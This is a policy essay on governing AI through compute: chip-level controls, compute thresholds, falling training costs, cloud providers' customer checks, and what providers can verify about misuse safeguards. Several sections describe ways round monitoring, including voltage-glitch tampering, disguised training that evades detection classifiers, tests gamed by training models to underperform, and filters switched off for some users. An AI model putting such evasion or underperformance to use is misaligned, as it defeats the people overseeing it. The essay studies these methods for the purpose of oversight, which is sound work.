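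The ratings are one researcher's reading of the literature, but the gap they show is hard to dispute. Location verification has working prototypes, while Ansari found that nobody had manufactured either flexHEG or the embedded off-switches, or tested them against physical attack.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, a taxonomy from July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of an international agreement into three tasks: stopping violations at monitored sites, making sure that new chips go to those sites, and finding chips that are elsewhere. They compare eight proposals and find that most attention has gone to the first task, which they think is solvable because inspectors could cut the power to a monitored site as a last resort. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first.

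Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but had located the data centres of only 15 percent. It looked only for large sites, so a more thorough search would find more. Satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones. Running at 40 percent of their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, 10,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about five months. A site small enough to escape notice could therefore train a model above the compute threshold in some laws, though probably not one that matched the frontier. None of the mechanisms described here would affect such a site if its chips had no built-in rules.

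### Security holes and the Clipper chip

The most heated objection is that attackers could also exploit a mechanism for controlling chips. In 1993 the US National Security Agency developed the Clipper chip, which encrypted phone calls and data but gave law enforcement a way to decrypt them. The government insisted the chip was secure, but a year later a researcher at AT&T found a serious flaw in the access mechanism. Only one commercial phone ever used the chip.

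The Center for Cybersecurity Policy sees the same danger in the Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress that would require location verification on exported AI chips. American hospitals, military systems and power companies may use the same chips as foreign buyers. If hackers found a flaw in the mechanism, they could learn where sensitive chips are, or perhaps shut them down. Old chips would keep their flaws for years. The center also fears that extra components would slow the chips and drive foreign customers to Chinese suppliers.

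In defense of the bill, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* distinguishes location software from the Clipper chip, which let the government read private messages. The software measures only the delay of a signal and has no access to the chip's work. It needs no new hardware, the chip's owner controls it, and companies would contact the government only if they found credible evidence of smuggling. The group also points out that the bill can't be read as requiring a kill switch.

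This is a good defence of location verification, but it doesn't apply to the mechanisms that could enforce safeguards. An expiring licence is a kill switch by design, and a guarantee processor reads everything that enters or leaves the chip. The Action Fund defends location checks by promising that they can neither shut down a chip nor read its data, so it concedes much of the objection to stronger mechanisms.

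Supporters of flexHEG respond differently, by proposing openness. Petrie and colleagues want to publish their design so that anyone can look for flaws, whereas Clipper's was secret. They also suggest that governments could use the devices only to verify claims, not to block anything. That would remove the kill switch, but a developer that refused to comply could keep using its chips.

Petrie and Aarne suggest that developers might accept a performance loss of 1 to 2 percent, or 5 percent if a regulation required it. These are targets, and nobody can measure the actual loss until someone builds the hardware.

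### Tampering

The owner of a chip can attack it in private for as long as they like. Petrie and Aarne describe a common method in which the attacker replaces the firmware, then disturbs the chip's voltage at the exact moment it checks the manufacturer's signature. If the chip has no protection against this, the check can pass by mistake. Tee and Happel mention more expensive methods, in which a laboratory uses ion beams or laser microscopes to extract the secret key.

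Ansari argues that the protection a chip needs depends on who is trying to evade the rules. Companies will mostly look for flaws in software, and existing techniques can in principle stop them. A state can take chips apart, but it can't easily do this to thousands of them one at a time. Ansari therefore thinks that tampering need only be expensive for companies and detectable when states do it. Minimum safeguards for commercial developers would mostly need protection against companies, so they are an easier case than a treaty.

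This argument has two weak points. A flaw in the firmware or design could affect every chip of that type, and an attacker who found it would not have to open any of them. Detection also depends on inspectors not being fooled. According to a 2026 indictment described in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, smugglers sent servers to China and showed inspectors dummy machines with copied serial numbers in their place. One of the accused allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

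### Chips already in use

Adding flexHEG to new chips would not affect chips already in use. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding it to all the leading chip designs would take one to four years. Older chips would then remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If manufacturers started at the beginning of 2027, the changeover would end between late 2030 and late 2034. Petrie and Aarne had hoped for large-scale use by 2027, which is no longer realistic for hardware built into the chip.

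The concentration of chipmaking makes it possible to impose such a design on the whole industry. Ansari believes this concentration could erode by about 2032 on a pessimistic view and 2036 on an optimistic one. On the slower estimates, flexHEG would not be ready by 2032.

Updating the firmware of existing chips would be faster than waiting for new ones. Petrie and Aarne think an update might make existing chips require regular authorisation, provided the manufacturers cooperated. But owners could try to reinstall the old firmware, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* judges that the H100's protection against this is probably too weak. Petrie and Aarne also consider adding parts to servers already in use, such as by replacing the component that connects each server to the network. This would also avoid the wait for new chips, but an attacker could separate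 such a part from the chip more easily than one built into it.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) accepts that much of the world's compute will remain outside any hardware scheme during the transition, but expects that share to shrink as new chips replace old ones. Such a decline is plausible if every major manufacturer takes part. In the meantime, a developer could avoid the rules by buying or renting older chips, but would need more of them and more electricity to do the same work.

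## The case that compute is the wrong point of control

Conditions on cloud services and mechanisms in chips are both based on the assumption that controlling large amounts of compute means controlling dangerous models. Some critics doubt that the amount of compute used to train a model shows whether it is dangerous. Others object that the power to refuse compute would favour a few companies and governments and leave everyone else worse defended. Another objection is that buyers would respond to conditions by finding other suppliers.

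### Training compute as a measure of danger

In 2024, President Biden's executive order and the EU's AI Act both used training compute to pick out models for scrutiny. The order set the threshold at 10^26 operations and the Act at 10^25. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, found no scientific justification for either number and expected such thresholds to fail.

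Hooker's main evidence is that small models keep overtaking large ones. Falcon 180B, with 180 billion weights, performed worse than Meta's Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion. Among models with at most 13 billion weights, the best scores on a public leaderboard rose from about 39 to 77 percent in two years. She attributes such gains to better data and to techniques that add little to training compute, such as distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a large one. Her examples compare numbers of weights rather than compute, and a small model trained on a lot of text can use as much compute as a large one trained on little.

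She also points out that two models trained with the same compute get the same operation count even if only one of them has had refusal training. Developers could also game the count. The executive order set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological data, which a developer could avoid by keeping the biological share just under half. One biological model exceeded that threshold sixfold but was not clearly more dangerous than its predecessors.

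Hooker would replace the fixed number with an index of several measures, including tests for specific dangers, and scrutinise roughly the top 5 to 10 percent of models each year. The EU sets its poverty line in a similar way, at 60 percent of median income, so the line moves as incomes do.

Heim and Koessler accept that training compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk. More compute reduces a model's prediction errors, fewer errors usually mean more abilities, and more abilities usually mean more danger, but each of these relationships is imprecise. They would therefore use a compute threshold only to decide which models to test, and choose each model's safeguards based on the results.

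Training compute is a crude measure, but it has practical advantages for that purpose. A developer can estimate it before the run begins, whereas Hooker's index requires testing a finished model. Tests are also easier to cheat. A developer could train a model to do badly on them, but cutting compute to stay under a threshold usually produces a worse model.

This answers Hooker well on permission to train, because a provider has to know before training whether the rule applies. It is less convincing on permission to release, because the model already exists by then and a regulator that can test it has little reason to rely on the operation count. A scheme that required both permissions could use compute for the first and something like Hooker's index for the second.

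### What reasoning models changed

Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the compute used in pre-training, the long first stage of training, because the later stages, called post-training, usually added only about 1 percent. They knew that post-training could bring the same improvement as 5 to 20 times more training compute, but they did not expect it to put a model several generations ahead.

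Soon afterwards, developers began to release reasoning models, which learn in post-training to work through a problem at length before answering. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, these were as big an improvement on some benchmarks as the Transformer, the design behind nearly all modern language models. OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model.

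*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) combines 38 benchmarks into a single scale of ability. GPT-5 scores 2.65 on it, while GPT-4.5, which used more training compute, scores 2.09. That gap is about a year's progress, since the best models had been gaining about 0.55 a year. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was current, had defended thresholds by arguing that the leading language models consistently had the most training compute. GPT-5 broke that pattern, though Epoch AI thought GPT-6 would probably return to it.

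Reasoning models also use more compute each time they answer, which a training threshold does not count. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that if a threshold did count this compute, the total would depend on how people used the model, so a developer could not know in advance whether the rule applied. But the gains from this extra compute may level off. A GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times more compute per answer might get no benefit from most of it.

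Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, adds that anyone who needs a great deal of compute to make a model dangerous may have to use a large cluster, which a government could already be monitoring. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to be able to halt AI development. If he is right, a rule that covered all large rentals would still give compute providers some power over such users.

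### When a 10^26 model costs 10^24

Hooker's index would not solve the problem that the compute needed for any given ability keeps falling. Once a developer needs only a little compute, no provider can withhold it, however well the regulator measures danger.

Suppose a model trained in December 2026 uses 10^26 operations, and the compute needed to match it falls by a factor of three each year. After t years, a matching model needs 10^26 / 3^t operations, which falls to 10^24 when t = ln 100 / ln 3, or about 4.2 years. By February 2031, a developer could match the 2026 model with a hundredth of the compute.

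A run of 10^26 operations takes 16,000 H100s about three months, but 160 H100s, or 20 ordinary servers, could complete a run of 10^24 in the same time. Heim and Koessler put the rental cost of the larger run at $70 million in 2024, and the smaller run would cost $700,000 at the same prices. Many universities and medium-sized companies could afford that, and an order of this size would not stand out in a provider's accounts.

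Threefold a year is near the low end of recent estimates. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimates threefold, but for the cost of running models, not training them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an older estimate, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, that the training compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold fall each year. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is sixfold. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho raises his best guess to tenfold when he includes post-training. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks only at the models that reached each level of ability with the least compute so far, and finds a much faster fall.

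| Yearly fall in compute for a fixed ability | Source | Years until 10^26 becomes 10^24 |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Epoch AI, low end of an 80 percent range | 6.6 |
| 3-fold | *The Price of Progress* | 4.2 |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 2.6 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI, best guess | 2.0 |
| 60-fold | MIRI, for developers catching up | 1.1 |

All of these numbers are uncertain. Companies rarely publish their training compute, benchmarks become too easy within a year or two, and some developers train their models to do well on them. Ho and colleagues' range runs from no improvement to a fiftyfold improvement.

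There is also some evidence that efficiency gains depend on large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the Transformer with an older design, the LSTM, and found that the Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute in a run of 10^15 operations but 26 times less in one of 3 × 10^16. If the same holds for other improvements, a developer without access to large clusters would miss part of the gain, so controls on compute would also slow its progress in efficiency. Epoch AI finds this plausible but points out that the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations and the paper extrapolates to runs 100,000 times larger.

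Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, can reduce the compute needed to build a capable model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the original model's abilities with 3 percent of its training compute. A developer that can train on a frontier model's answers may therefore catch up faster than one that starts from scratch.

A regulator could respond by lowering the threshold each year, but the rules would then cover more and more start-ups and university laboratories. Even a fixed threshold covers more models over time, because developers keep spending more and chips keep improving. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 81 models would exceed 10^26 operations by the end of 2028. A regulator that left the threshold alone could have a growing workload and still miss small models as dangerous as those the threshold was meant to catch.

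Supporters of thresholds reply that the best models keep improving too. Heim and Koessler suggest that a threshold could track the largest training run, perhaps at a tenth of its compute. Training compute has grown about fourfold a year. If that continued until February 2031, the largest runs would use about 3 × 10^28 operations, and a model trained with 10^24 would be far behind the best. But this is reassuring only if a model's danger depends on how far ahead of other models it is. A model that can help someone make a pathogen in 2026 can still do so in 2031, unless defences have improved.

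Controlling compute therefore delays the spread of a dangerous ability but does not prevent it. In this example the delay is about four years at the threefold rate and two at the tenfold rate. Barnett concludes that governments should act early, while the delay is still long. He would also restrict research that makes training more efficient, which goes far beyond what minimum safeguards require.

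### Training across many sites

A developer could also avoid attention by dividing a large run among many small sites. The largest companies already spread training over several of their own data centres, as Google did over its private network for Gemini Ultra in 2023. Dividing a run makes it harder to see by satellite, but the owner still knows about every chip.

Decentralised training, in which many separate owners contribute machines over the ordinary internet, is harder to control. In late 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect used machines on three continents to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on a trillion tokens (fragments of text). By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token, the training took about 6 × 10^22 operations, less than a thousandth of 10^26. Larger runs have followed, so this figure is not an upper limit.

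Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* explains why training runs split across data centres threaten customer checks that apply only above a compute threshold, such as those in California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. If 100 data centres each contributed 10^24 operations to a run of 10^26, none would have to check the customer.

Barnett suggests limiting how much memory an unmonitored cluster may have, or asking internet companies to look for the traffic that such training produces, though he admits that a skilled group might disguise the traffic. Training this way would be slower for an ordinary commercial developer, which would still need a lot of visible hardware to serve its customers. The gap therefore matters more for a group that wants a model for its own use and doesn't mind waiting.

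### Who holds the power to refuse

*The Open-Weight Paradox* looks at compute from the perspective of countries that have very little of it. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of these offer GPUs. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance and China about 15 percent. For most other governments, the best chance of having their own advanced AI system is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and adapt.

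People who download a model can leave out its filters, so strict minimum safeguards on compute might amount to a ban on publishing the weights of frontier models. A country without its own chips would then have to send its citizens' data to a foreign company or accept a weaker model.

In the essay *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, expects restrictions to drive people towards unsupervised suppliers. He cites an American prosecution of a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, and a survey in which 69 percent of organisations had evidence or suspected that employees were using banned AI tools. The smuggling case shows that some buyers evade controls, but not how many others gave up. The survey is weaker evidence, because ignoring an employer's ban is much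 easier than secretly obtaining thousands of chips.

But Gomes still supports rules based on compute. He wants weights to circulate freely and compliance to be checked through chips, using signed records of large training runs and regular compliance reports. Regional bodies such as the African Union or the Association of Southeast Asian Nations would verify the results, so that poorer countries would not depend on the US government's judgement. He objects to restrictions that offer no supervised alternative and give the excluded countries no say. The weakness of his proposal is that it relies partly on flexHEG, which nobody has built.

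Concentrated power is also a problem inside the countries that have the chips. Sastry and colleagues warn that companies could use such controls against their rivals. Google or SpaceX, for example, could use a safety rule as an excuse to refuse computing power to Anthropic, which competes with both.

Suppliers can already turn away customers for most commercial reasons, though, so a published minimum, with a regulator making decisions that developers could appeal, could protect developers from their suppliers as well as restrain them. This argument is weaker when the danger comes from the government. A state that can withhold compute over missing safeguards against bioweapons could later add conditions about political speech. Appeals and regular reviews would help only as long as courts and legislatures were willing to oppose the government.

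### The resilience argument

Other critics would instead put the effort into making society harder to harm. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want it to become central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want protections beyond non-proliferation (keeping the models out of the wrong hands) and training models to behave well. They do not discuss chips, but controls on compute are largely a form of non-proliferation.

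*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) makes the argument at greater length. In one of its examples, a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the email is for marketing or fraud, but the recipient's email service can check for suspicious senders and links. Such defences work whichever model the attacker used, including one from a developer that no supplier checked.

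Restrictions can also weaken defenders. A hospital looking for security flaws in its own network needs the same abilities as someone trying to break in, so a filter that blocks the attacker may block the hospital too. If the attacker then obtains a stolen or foreign model without filters, the attacker is better equipped than the hospital. A society that had relied on keeping such models scarce would be badly prepared for this.

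Supporters of minimum safeguards can reply that these need not keep models from defenders. Identity checks can reserve the riskiest abilities for hospitals and security researchers, with filters left on for everyone else. This would work better for large institutions than for volunteers who maintain free software, many of whom have no employer to vouch for them.

The more important reply is that, although software companies can sometimes repair a flaw within days, better ventilation, faster vaccine production and screening of DNA orders take years. Kapoor and colleagues argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society. That limit would also slow efforts to build resilience, and they acknowledge that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time. If compute controls delay the spread of a dangerous ability by two to four years, the delay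 is worth most to a government that uses it to build defences.

Resilience and compute controls therefore compete for money and political attention more than they conflict in principle. They do conflict over open-weight models, because a government that expects every AI capability to spread within a few years has less reason to accept the drawbacks of holding one back.

### Whether conditions drive buyers away

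Compute gives the United States leverage only as long as buyers want American chips. Nvidia and some American officials argue that restrictions reduce that leverage. In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the export controls on China a failure and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from nearly 95 percent to 50 percent in four years.

The argument depends on software as well as sales. Most AI programmers use CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on its chips, and rewriting their programs for another company's chips is expensive. A customer forced to switch pays this cost once and then has little reason to return. The customer's money goes to Nvidia's rival, and the customer's engineers help find faults in the rival's software.

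The Trump administration adopted much of this reasoning. In May 2025 it withdrew a rule that would have limited how much AI computing power companies could send to many countries. In July Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, argued for selling China enough chips, though not the best ones, to keep its developers dependent on American technology. In August the government agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell certain weaker chips in China in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In its AI Action Plan, the administration applied similar reasoning to friendly countries, which it expected to turn to America's rivals if the United States did not meet their demand.

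These arguments were about export bans, but they could also apply to safety conditions. A buyer that has to satisfy a foreign regulator every year may look for another supplier even if the present conditions are easy to meet, because they could become stricter. Mechanisms inside the chips would add to this worry. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over claims that its H20 chip could be tracked or shut down remotely, which Nvidia denied.

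Those who favour tight controls answer that China would build its own chips anyway. It set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the main American controls on AI chips. In 2025 Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying some Nvidia chips that the United States was willing to sell. On this view, Chinese chipmakers are limited mainly by how many advanced chips they can make, so more American sales would do little to hold them back but would immediately give Chinese developers more compute. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

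Both sides have a point, but their arguments are partly about different products. Selling finished chips can keep a customer dependent, whereas selling the machines that make chips helps a competitor replace those chips with its own. A government could therefore accept Nvidia's argument about chips and still refuse to export lithography machines. Advocates of control can also argue that unused leverage protects no one, especially if better algorithms and foreign chips will weaken it anyway.

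A condition should also drive away fewer buyers than a ban, because a developer can keep its access by complying. Suppose filters and monitoring add 5 percent to a developer's compute costs, while a rival's chips do half as much work for the same money. Complying is then much cheaper than switching. A government that fears dependence on the United States may still pay for worse chips to be free of American conditions.

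*The Open-Weight Paradox* suggests turning the condition into an incentive. Manufacturers that built verifiable safeguards into their chips would get permission to sell them in more countries, and buyers would get better chips than they otherwise could. An American programme of 2007 offers a precedent. It let approved companies in China buy certain controlled goods without a separate licence for each purchase if they accepted monitoring. Buyers would have reason to accept the exchange only while American chips remained clearly better than those they could get without conditions.

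## Which safeguards a compute provider can verify

A safety condition on compute works only if someone checks that developers meet it. The compute provider is an obvious candidate because it has the customer's contract and payment records and usually keeps the machines in its own buildings. These records and machines are good evidence of who is using how much compute, but not of most misuse safeguards, which are software that the developer writes and runs itself.

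### Customer identity

Providers already collect customers' names, addresses, bank details and identity documents, as well as technical data such as the IP addresses and time zones they log in from. Heim and colleagues warn that customers can fake much of this. A developer that wanted to hide its owners could rent computing power through a new company with a harmless name and a hired director.

Banks have the same problem with high-risk customers, and sometimes commission an intelligence report on a company and the people who control it. Heim and colleagues suggest that compute providers could do this too. The work is slow and requires specialists, but few customers rent enough compute to need it. An independent firm could also investigate a developer once and give the result to every provider. Someone would have to repeat the check periodically, because companies change hands and can sublet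 their machines.

### The size of a training run

A provider can estimate the size of a run from its own records. Suppose a developer rents 50,000 chips for 90 days. Each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, and the developer achieves 40 percent of that speed on average. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the total is

50,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

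The number of chips and the length of the rental come from the provider's billing records, so the customer can hardly falsify them, and the calculation takes almost no effort.

The 40 percent utilization figure is easier to dispute. Running at full speed throughout, the chips would have performed 3.9 × 10^26 operations, and the provider can give this figure as an upper limit without measuring anything. The limit doubles if the developer trains in 8-bit arithmetic, which the provider can't tell from a bill. But if a customer claimed to have reached only 25 percent, its total would be 9.7 × 10^25, just under a threshold of 10^26. The provider can check the claim against power consumption, network traffic and the activity counters built into the chips. Heim and colleagues interviewed six providers, large and small, and found that they often already collect such data to improve their services.

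A customer could also claim to have trained two models with 7.8 × 10^25 operations each, and the bill would be the same. Network records help check this claim, because machines that constantly exchange data are probably working on the same model.

Heim and colleagues want each provider to record how fast a customer can compute, as well as how much it has computed, to catch developers that split a run among several providers. A cluster of 50,000 chips with a combined top speed of 5 × 10^19 operations a second could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about two months. President Biden's executive order, while it was in force, would not have required the owner to report this cluster, because the threshold was 10^20 operations a second, twice the cluster's top speed.

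The provider can therefore use its records to establish that a rule for runs above 10^26 operations applies to this developer, but not that any filter is on, because the bill for training would be the same without filters.

### Training or inference

A regulator might approve a training run but not yet the model's release, or approve a customer only for serving models. The provider then needs to know whether the customer is training or serving a model on its machines.

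Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run in 2024 to be fairly obvious, because it would use tens of thousands of chips at a steady rate, with regular patterns of communication between them and little internet traffic. They cite a classifier (a program that sorts data into categories) that could tell ten designs of AI model apart with 95 percent accuracy, using data from more than 3,000 jobs on a computing cluster at MIT. They caution that software and hardware vary much more in a commercial cloud. They also think a 5 percent error rate could be too high if each false alarm meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

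Later experiments also simulated customers who try to hide what they are doing. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use. Taking these readings once a second doesn't slow the chip or expose anyone's code or data. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models: 867 of training, 352 of inference and 185 of other work, such as cryptocurrency mining. They tried to disguise 421 of the training runs. Their classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2 percent accuracy. It missed 1.1 percent of the training and wrongly flagged 3.1 percent of the non-training work.

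Hidden training is presumably rare, so most alarms could be false even at those error rates. Suppose a provider checks 1,000 jobs that customers have declared as inference, and 10 of them are really training. The classifier would probably catch all 10, but it would also flag about 30 of the other 990 jobs, so three out of four alarms would be false. The provider could reduce false alarms by watching each job for longer, since the published rates apply to 30-second samples. That helps less if something about a particular job keeps causing the same mistake. The provider could also make the classifier less sensitive, but it would then miss more hidden training.

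Rahman and Tajdari developed 20 families of disguise in five rounds and retrained the classifier after each round. The classifier averaged 95.2 percent accuracy on disguises left out of its training data, but it detected only 43 to 87 percent of disguised training when the disguise's designer had studied how an earlier version worked. It detected at least 99.6 percent of training that used several GPUs, because the chips exchange data in recognisable patterns. This is encouraging for frontier runs, which need thousands of GPUs, although the test machines had at most eight.

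Training is hard to hide partly because it takes more computation than inference. After a model processes a piece of text in training, the chips must also calculate how to change the weights, which takes about twice as much computation as the processing did. Training therefore needs about three times as much energy as inference on the same amount of text. A developer can spread this energy use over a longer period or reduce it by training less, but can't otherwise avoid it.

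The method fails if the developer can falsify the readings. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by measuring from outside. They clamped a probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 and sampled the current 10 million times a second. Their 930 five-second recordings covered 17 language models and 25 other kinds of activity. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models it had not seen. The most revealing moment is the weight update, when the chip's power use briefly drops while it waits for data from memory.

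Gargiulo and Kulp also recorded training that they had disguised in four ways. They trained the classifier on three of the disguises at a time and tested it on the fourth. It caught at least 99 percent of the training for three of the disguises, but an estimated 48 to 88 percent for the hardest one. Adding a rule based on the drop in power raised this to at least 98 percent. The disguises slowed training by between 28 and 69 percent. If they slowed a large run by as much, the 90 days in the earlier example would become 125 to 293 days, and the developer would have to pay for all of them.

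That experiment used a single chip, and someone has to install and protect the probes. Both studies also depend on the distinction between training and inference, which reasoning models are making less clear. A classifier of this kind identifies the type of work, but not the model or its safeguards.

### The security of the weights

A provider directly knows only its own part of the security around a developer's weights. According to Heim and colleagues, that part usually includes the building, the network, the hardware's firmware and the disposal of old equipment. The developer decides which employees may open the files and trains them in security. If the developer manages access with the provider's own tools, the provider may be able to see how many people have permission, but it won't know whether one of them has copied the weights to a laptop.

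An outside auditor can examine both the provider's safeguards and the developer's. Heim and colleagues mention FedRAMP, the American government's programme for approving cloud services, as a possible model for frontier providers' security standards. It sets stricter requirements for more sensitive uses. Such audits are thorough, which makes them expensive, and a developer can correct lapses before the auditors arrive.

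A promise not to release the weights is much harder to check. Providers measure the data leaving their buildings, and sometimes charge for it, so they would have a record of a large transfer. But at 10 gigabits a second, the 405-gigabyte file for Llama 3 405B would take less than six minutes to copy. The developer may also have a good reason to send it, such as supplying another company that serves the model. If the file is encrypted, the provider can't tell whether the developer is doing that or preparing to publish the weights. Enforcement therefore depends almost entirely on the contract, which can set a penalty for breaking the promise but can't get the copies back.

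### Tests, refusals, filters and monitoring

Before releasing a model, a developer may test whether it can help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. A provider normally gets its evidence from a report, because these tests look like any other inference on its machines. A dishonest developer could test a weaker version of the model or leave out the worst results.

Heim and colleagues suggest using confidential computing, the protected processing available on some recent chips, to prove that a particular model got a particular result on a particular test, without the developer having to reveal the model's weights. Several organisations were working on software for this in 2024, but nobody had fully validated it in commercial use. Even a reliable proof would not show whether the test was demanding enough. Experts in biology or computer security would have to judge that, and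 their time is probably the main expense.

Refusals are easier to check, since anyone with an account can send the model harmful requests and count how many it declines. This takes little money or time. But the developer may recognise the tester and apply stricter rules to that account. A tester who sees only the answers also can't be sure whether a refusal came from the model or from a separate filter, which matters if someone steals the weights, because they could then run the model without the filter.

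A developer that rents machines could give the provider a copy of its output filter, but this would not prove that the filter was on. The developer could turn it off for a few large customers, or set it to block almost nothing.

Account monitoring is even harder to verify, because it depends on people as well as software. A provider could ask how many accounts the developer has suspended, but the developer could invent the figure, and a low number might mean careless monitoring or well-behaved users. A better check is for auditors to stage an incident by spreading a suspicious project across several new accounts for a few weeks, then see whether anyone intervenes. This takes far more effort than testing refusals, and each attempt produces only one result.

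The table covers a developer that rents machines and runs its own software on them.

| What the condition concerns | What the provider can observe directly | What a third party can certify | What rests on contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identity and ownership | Documents, payments and login locations | Ownership, after an investigation | Honest answers about purpose and subletting |
| Size of a training run | Number of chips, hours and an upper limit on operations | How much of the total went into one model | Disclosure of compute used elsewhere |
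| Training or inference | Power, network traffic and chip activity | Error rate of the classifier | The declared purpose of each job |
| Security of stored weights | Its own buildings, networks and hardware | The developer's access controls at the time of the audit | Daily conduct of the developer's staff |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Nothing specific | That a particular version took the tests, and its results | New tests after the model changes |
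| Refusal behaviour | Answers to requests it sends as an ordinary user | Refusal rate on a set of test requests | The same behaviour towards all users |
| Output filters | Nothing, unless the servers attest their software | That an approved filter is loaded and works in tests | That every request passes through it |
| Account monitoring | Almost nothing | That the system exists and notices staged misuse | That staff act on warnings |
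| No release of weights | Large outgoing transfers, but not their contents | Who had access at the time of an audit | Almost everything |

The provider's own evidence is best for the first three rows, which describe the customer and its use of compute. These facts determine whether the rules apply to a developer. Most of the misuse safeguards are in the lower rows, where the provider sees little or nothing.

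### From managed services to private data centres

The provider can do much more in a managed model service, where it runs the model itself. It can install filters, keep records and suspend users without relying on the developer. The three largest American cloud providers all do some of this.

Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* describes how Google monitors the use of other companies' models that it classes as "Advanced AI", including every version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT Astra. Google logs all requests to these models and their answers, and keeps the logs for up to 30 days. Google and the model's developer search the logs with automated tools. Google employees may examine whatever the tools flag, and Google can suspend a customer that does not correct the problem.

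*Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes the equivalent system at AWS, Amazon's cloud business. AWS keeps all traffic with Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days, but for most OpenAI models it keeps only what its classifiers flag. It does not share the stored data with the models' developers, whereas Google requires customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to share their stored data with Anthropic. A developer that serves its model through AWS therefore depends on AWS to notice patterns of misuse in this data.

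Microsoft filters requests and answers in real time on the models it sells directly, including OpenAI's. When its software detects signs of abuse, it may select a sample of the customer's requests for review by other AI models and, if necessary, by employees.

Microsoft, Google and AWS all make exceptions to their monitoring. Microsoft lets approved customers switch off data storage and human review, though automated review may continue. Google exempts some projects from its "Advanced AI" rules if the model's developer agrees. Its rules for a version of its own Gemini 4 Argon, labelled "Cyber Permissive", also exempt customers with a negotiated cloud agreement from human review. Until December 31, 2026, AWS stores no data for certain business customers of Claude Fable. A hospital or bank may have legitimate reasons for not wanting a cloud company to keep its data. But a regulator relying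 on the monitoring would need to know which customers were exempt and what checks they carried out themselves.

Customers who rent machines and run their own models are subject to much more general terms. The acceptable use policy for all AWS services, last updated by AWS (2021), bans illegal activity, serious harm and attacks on computer systems. It does not require customers to put filters on their own models. Its closest provision allows AWS, when it suspects a violation, to consider the "policies and processes you have in place" to prevent violations. Google Cloud bans illegal activity and the distribution of viruses, and may suspend or terminate the service, but it also sets no minimum safeguards for customers' models.

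The terms are more specific for the cloud companies' AI services. AWS's responsible AI policy (2025) prohibits customers from deliberately circumventing safety filters and requires them to describe their intended uses if AWS asks. Microsoft's code of conduct is the most demanding. The April 2025 version requires customers to put "strong technical controls on inputs and outputs" in their applications, test them continuously and look for fraudulent users. According to Microsoft's *Summary of Changes* (2026), the code has also explicitly covered other companies' models on Microsoft's AI platform since June.

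Microsoft's code comes close to setting minimum safeguards by contract, and it shows that a large provider is willing to demand them in writing. But it lets the customer decide what counts as strong, and a developer that only rents machines is probably not using an AI service in the code's sense.

Some products fall between a managed service and a rented machine. AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection* covers models that customers build from Amazon's Nova models and run on an AWS service. AWS checks their inputs and outputs with automated classifiers, and no employee reads them. A cloud company can therefore monitor a customer's own version of a model if the company supplies the software that serves the model. An independent frontier developer would probably object to letting a supplier, which is sometimes also a competitor, serve and monitor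 its models this way.

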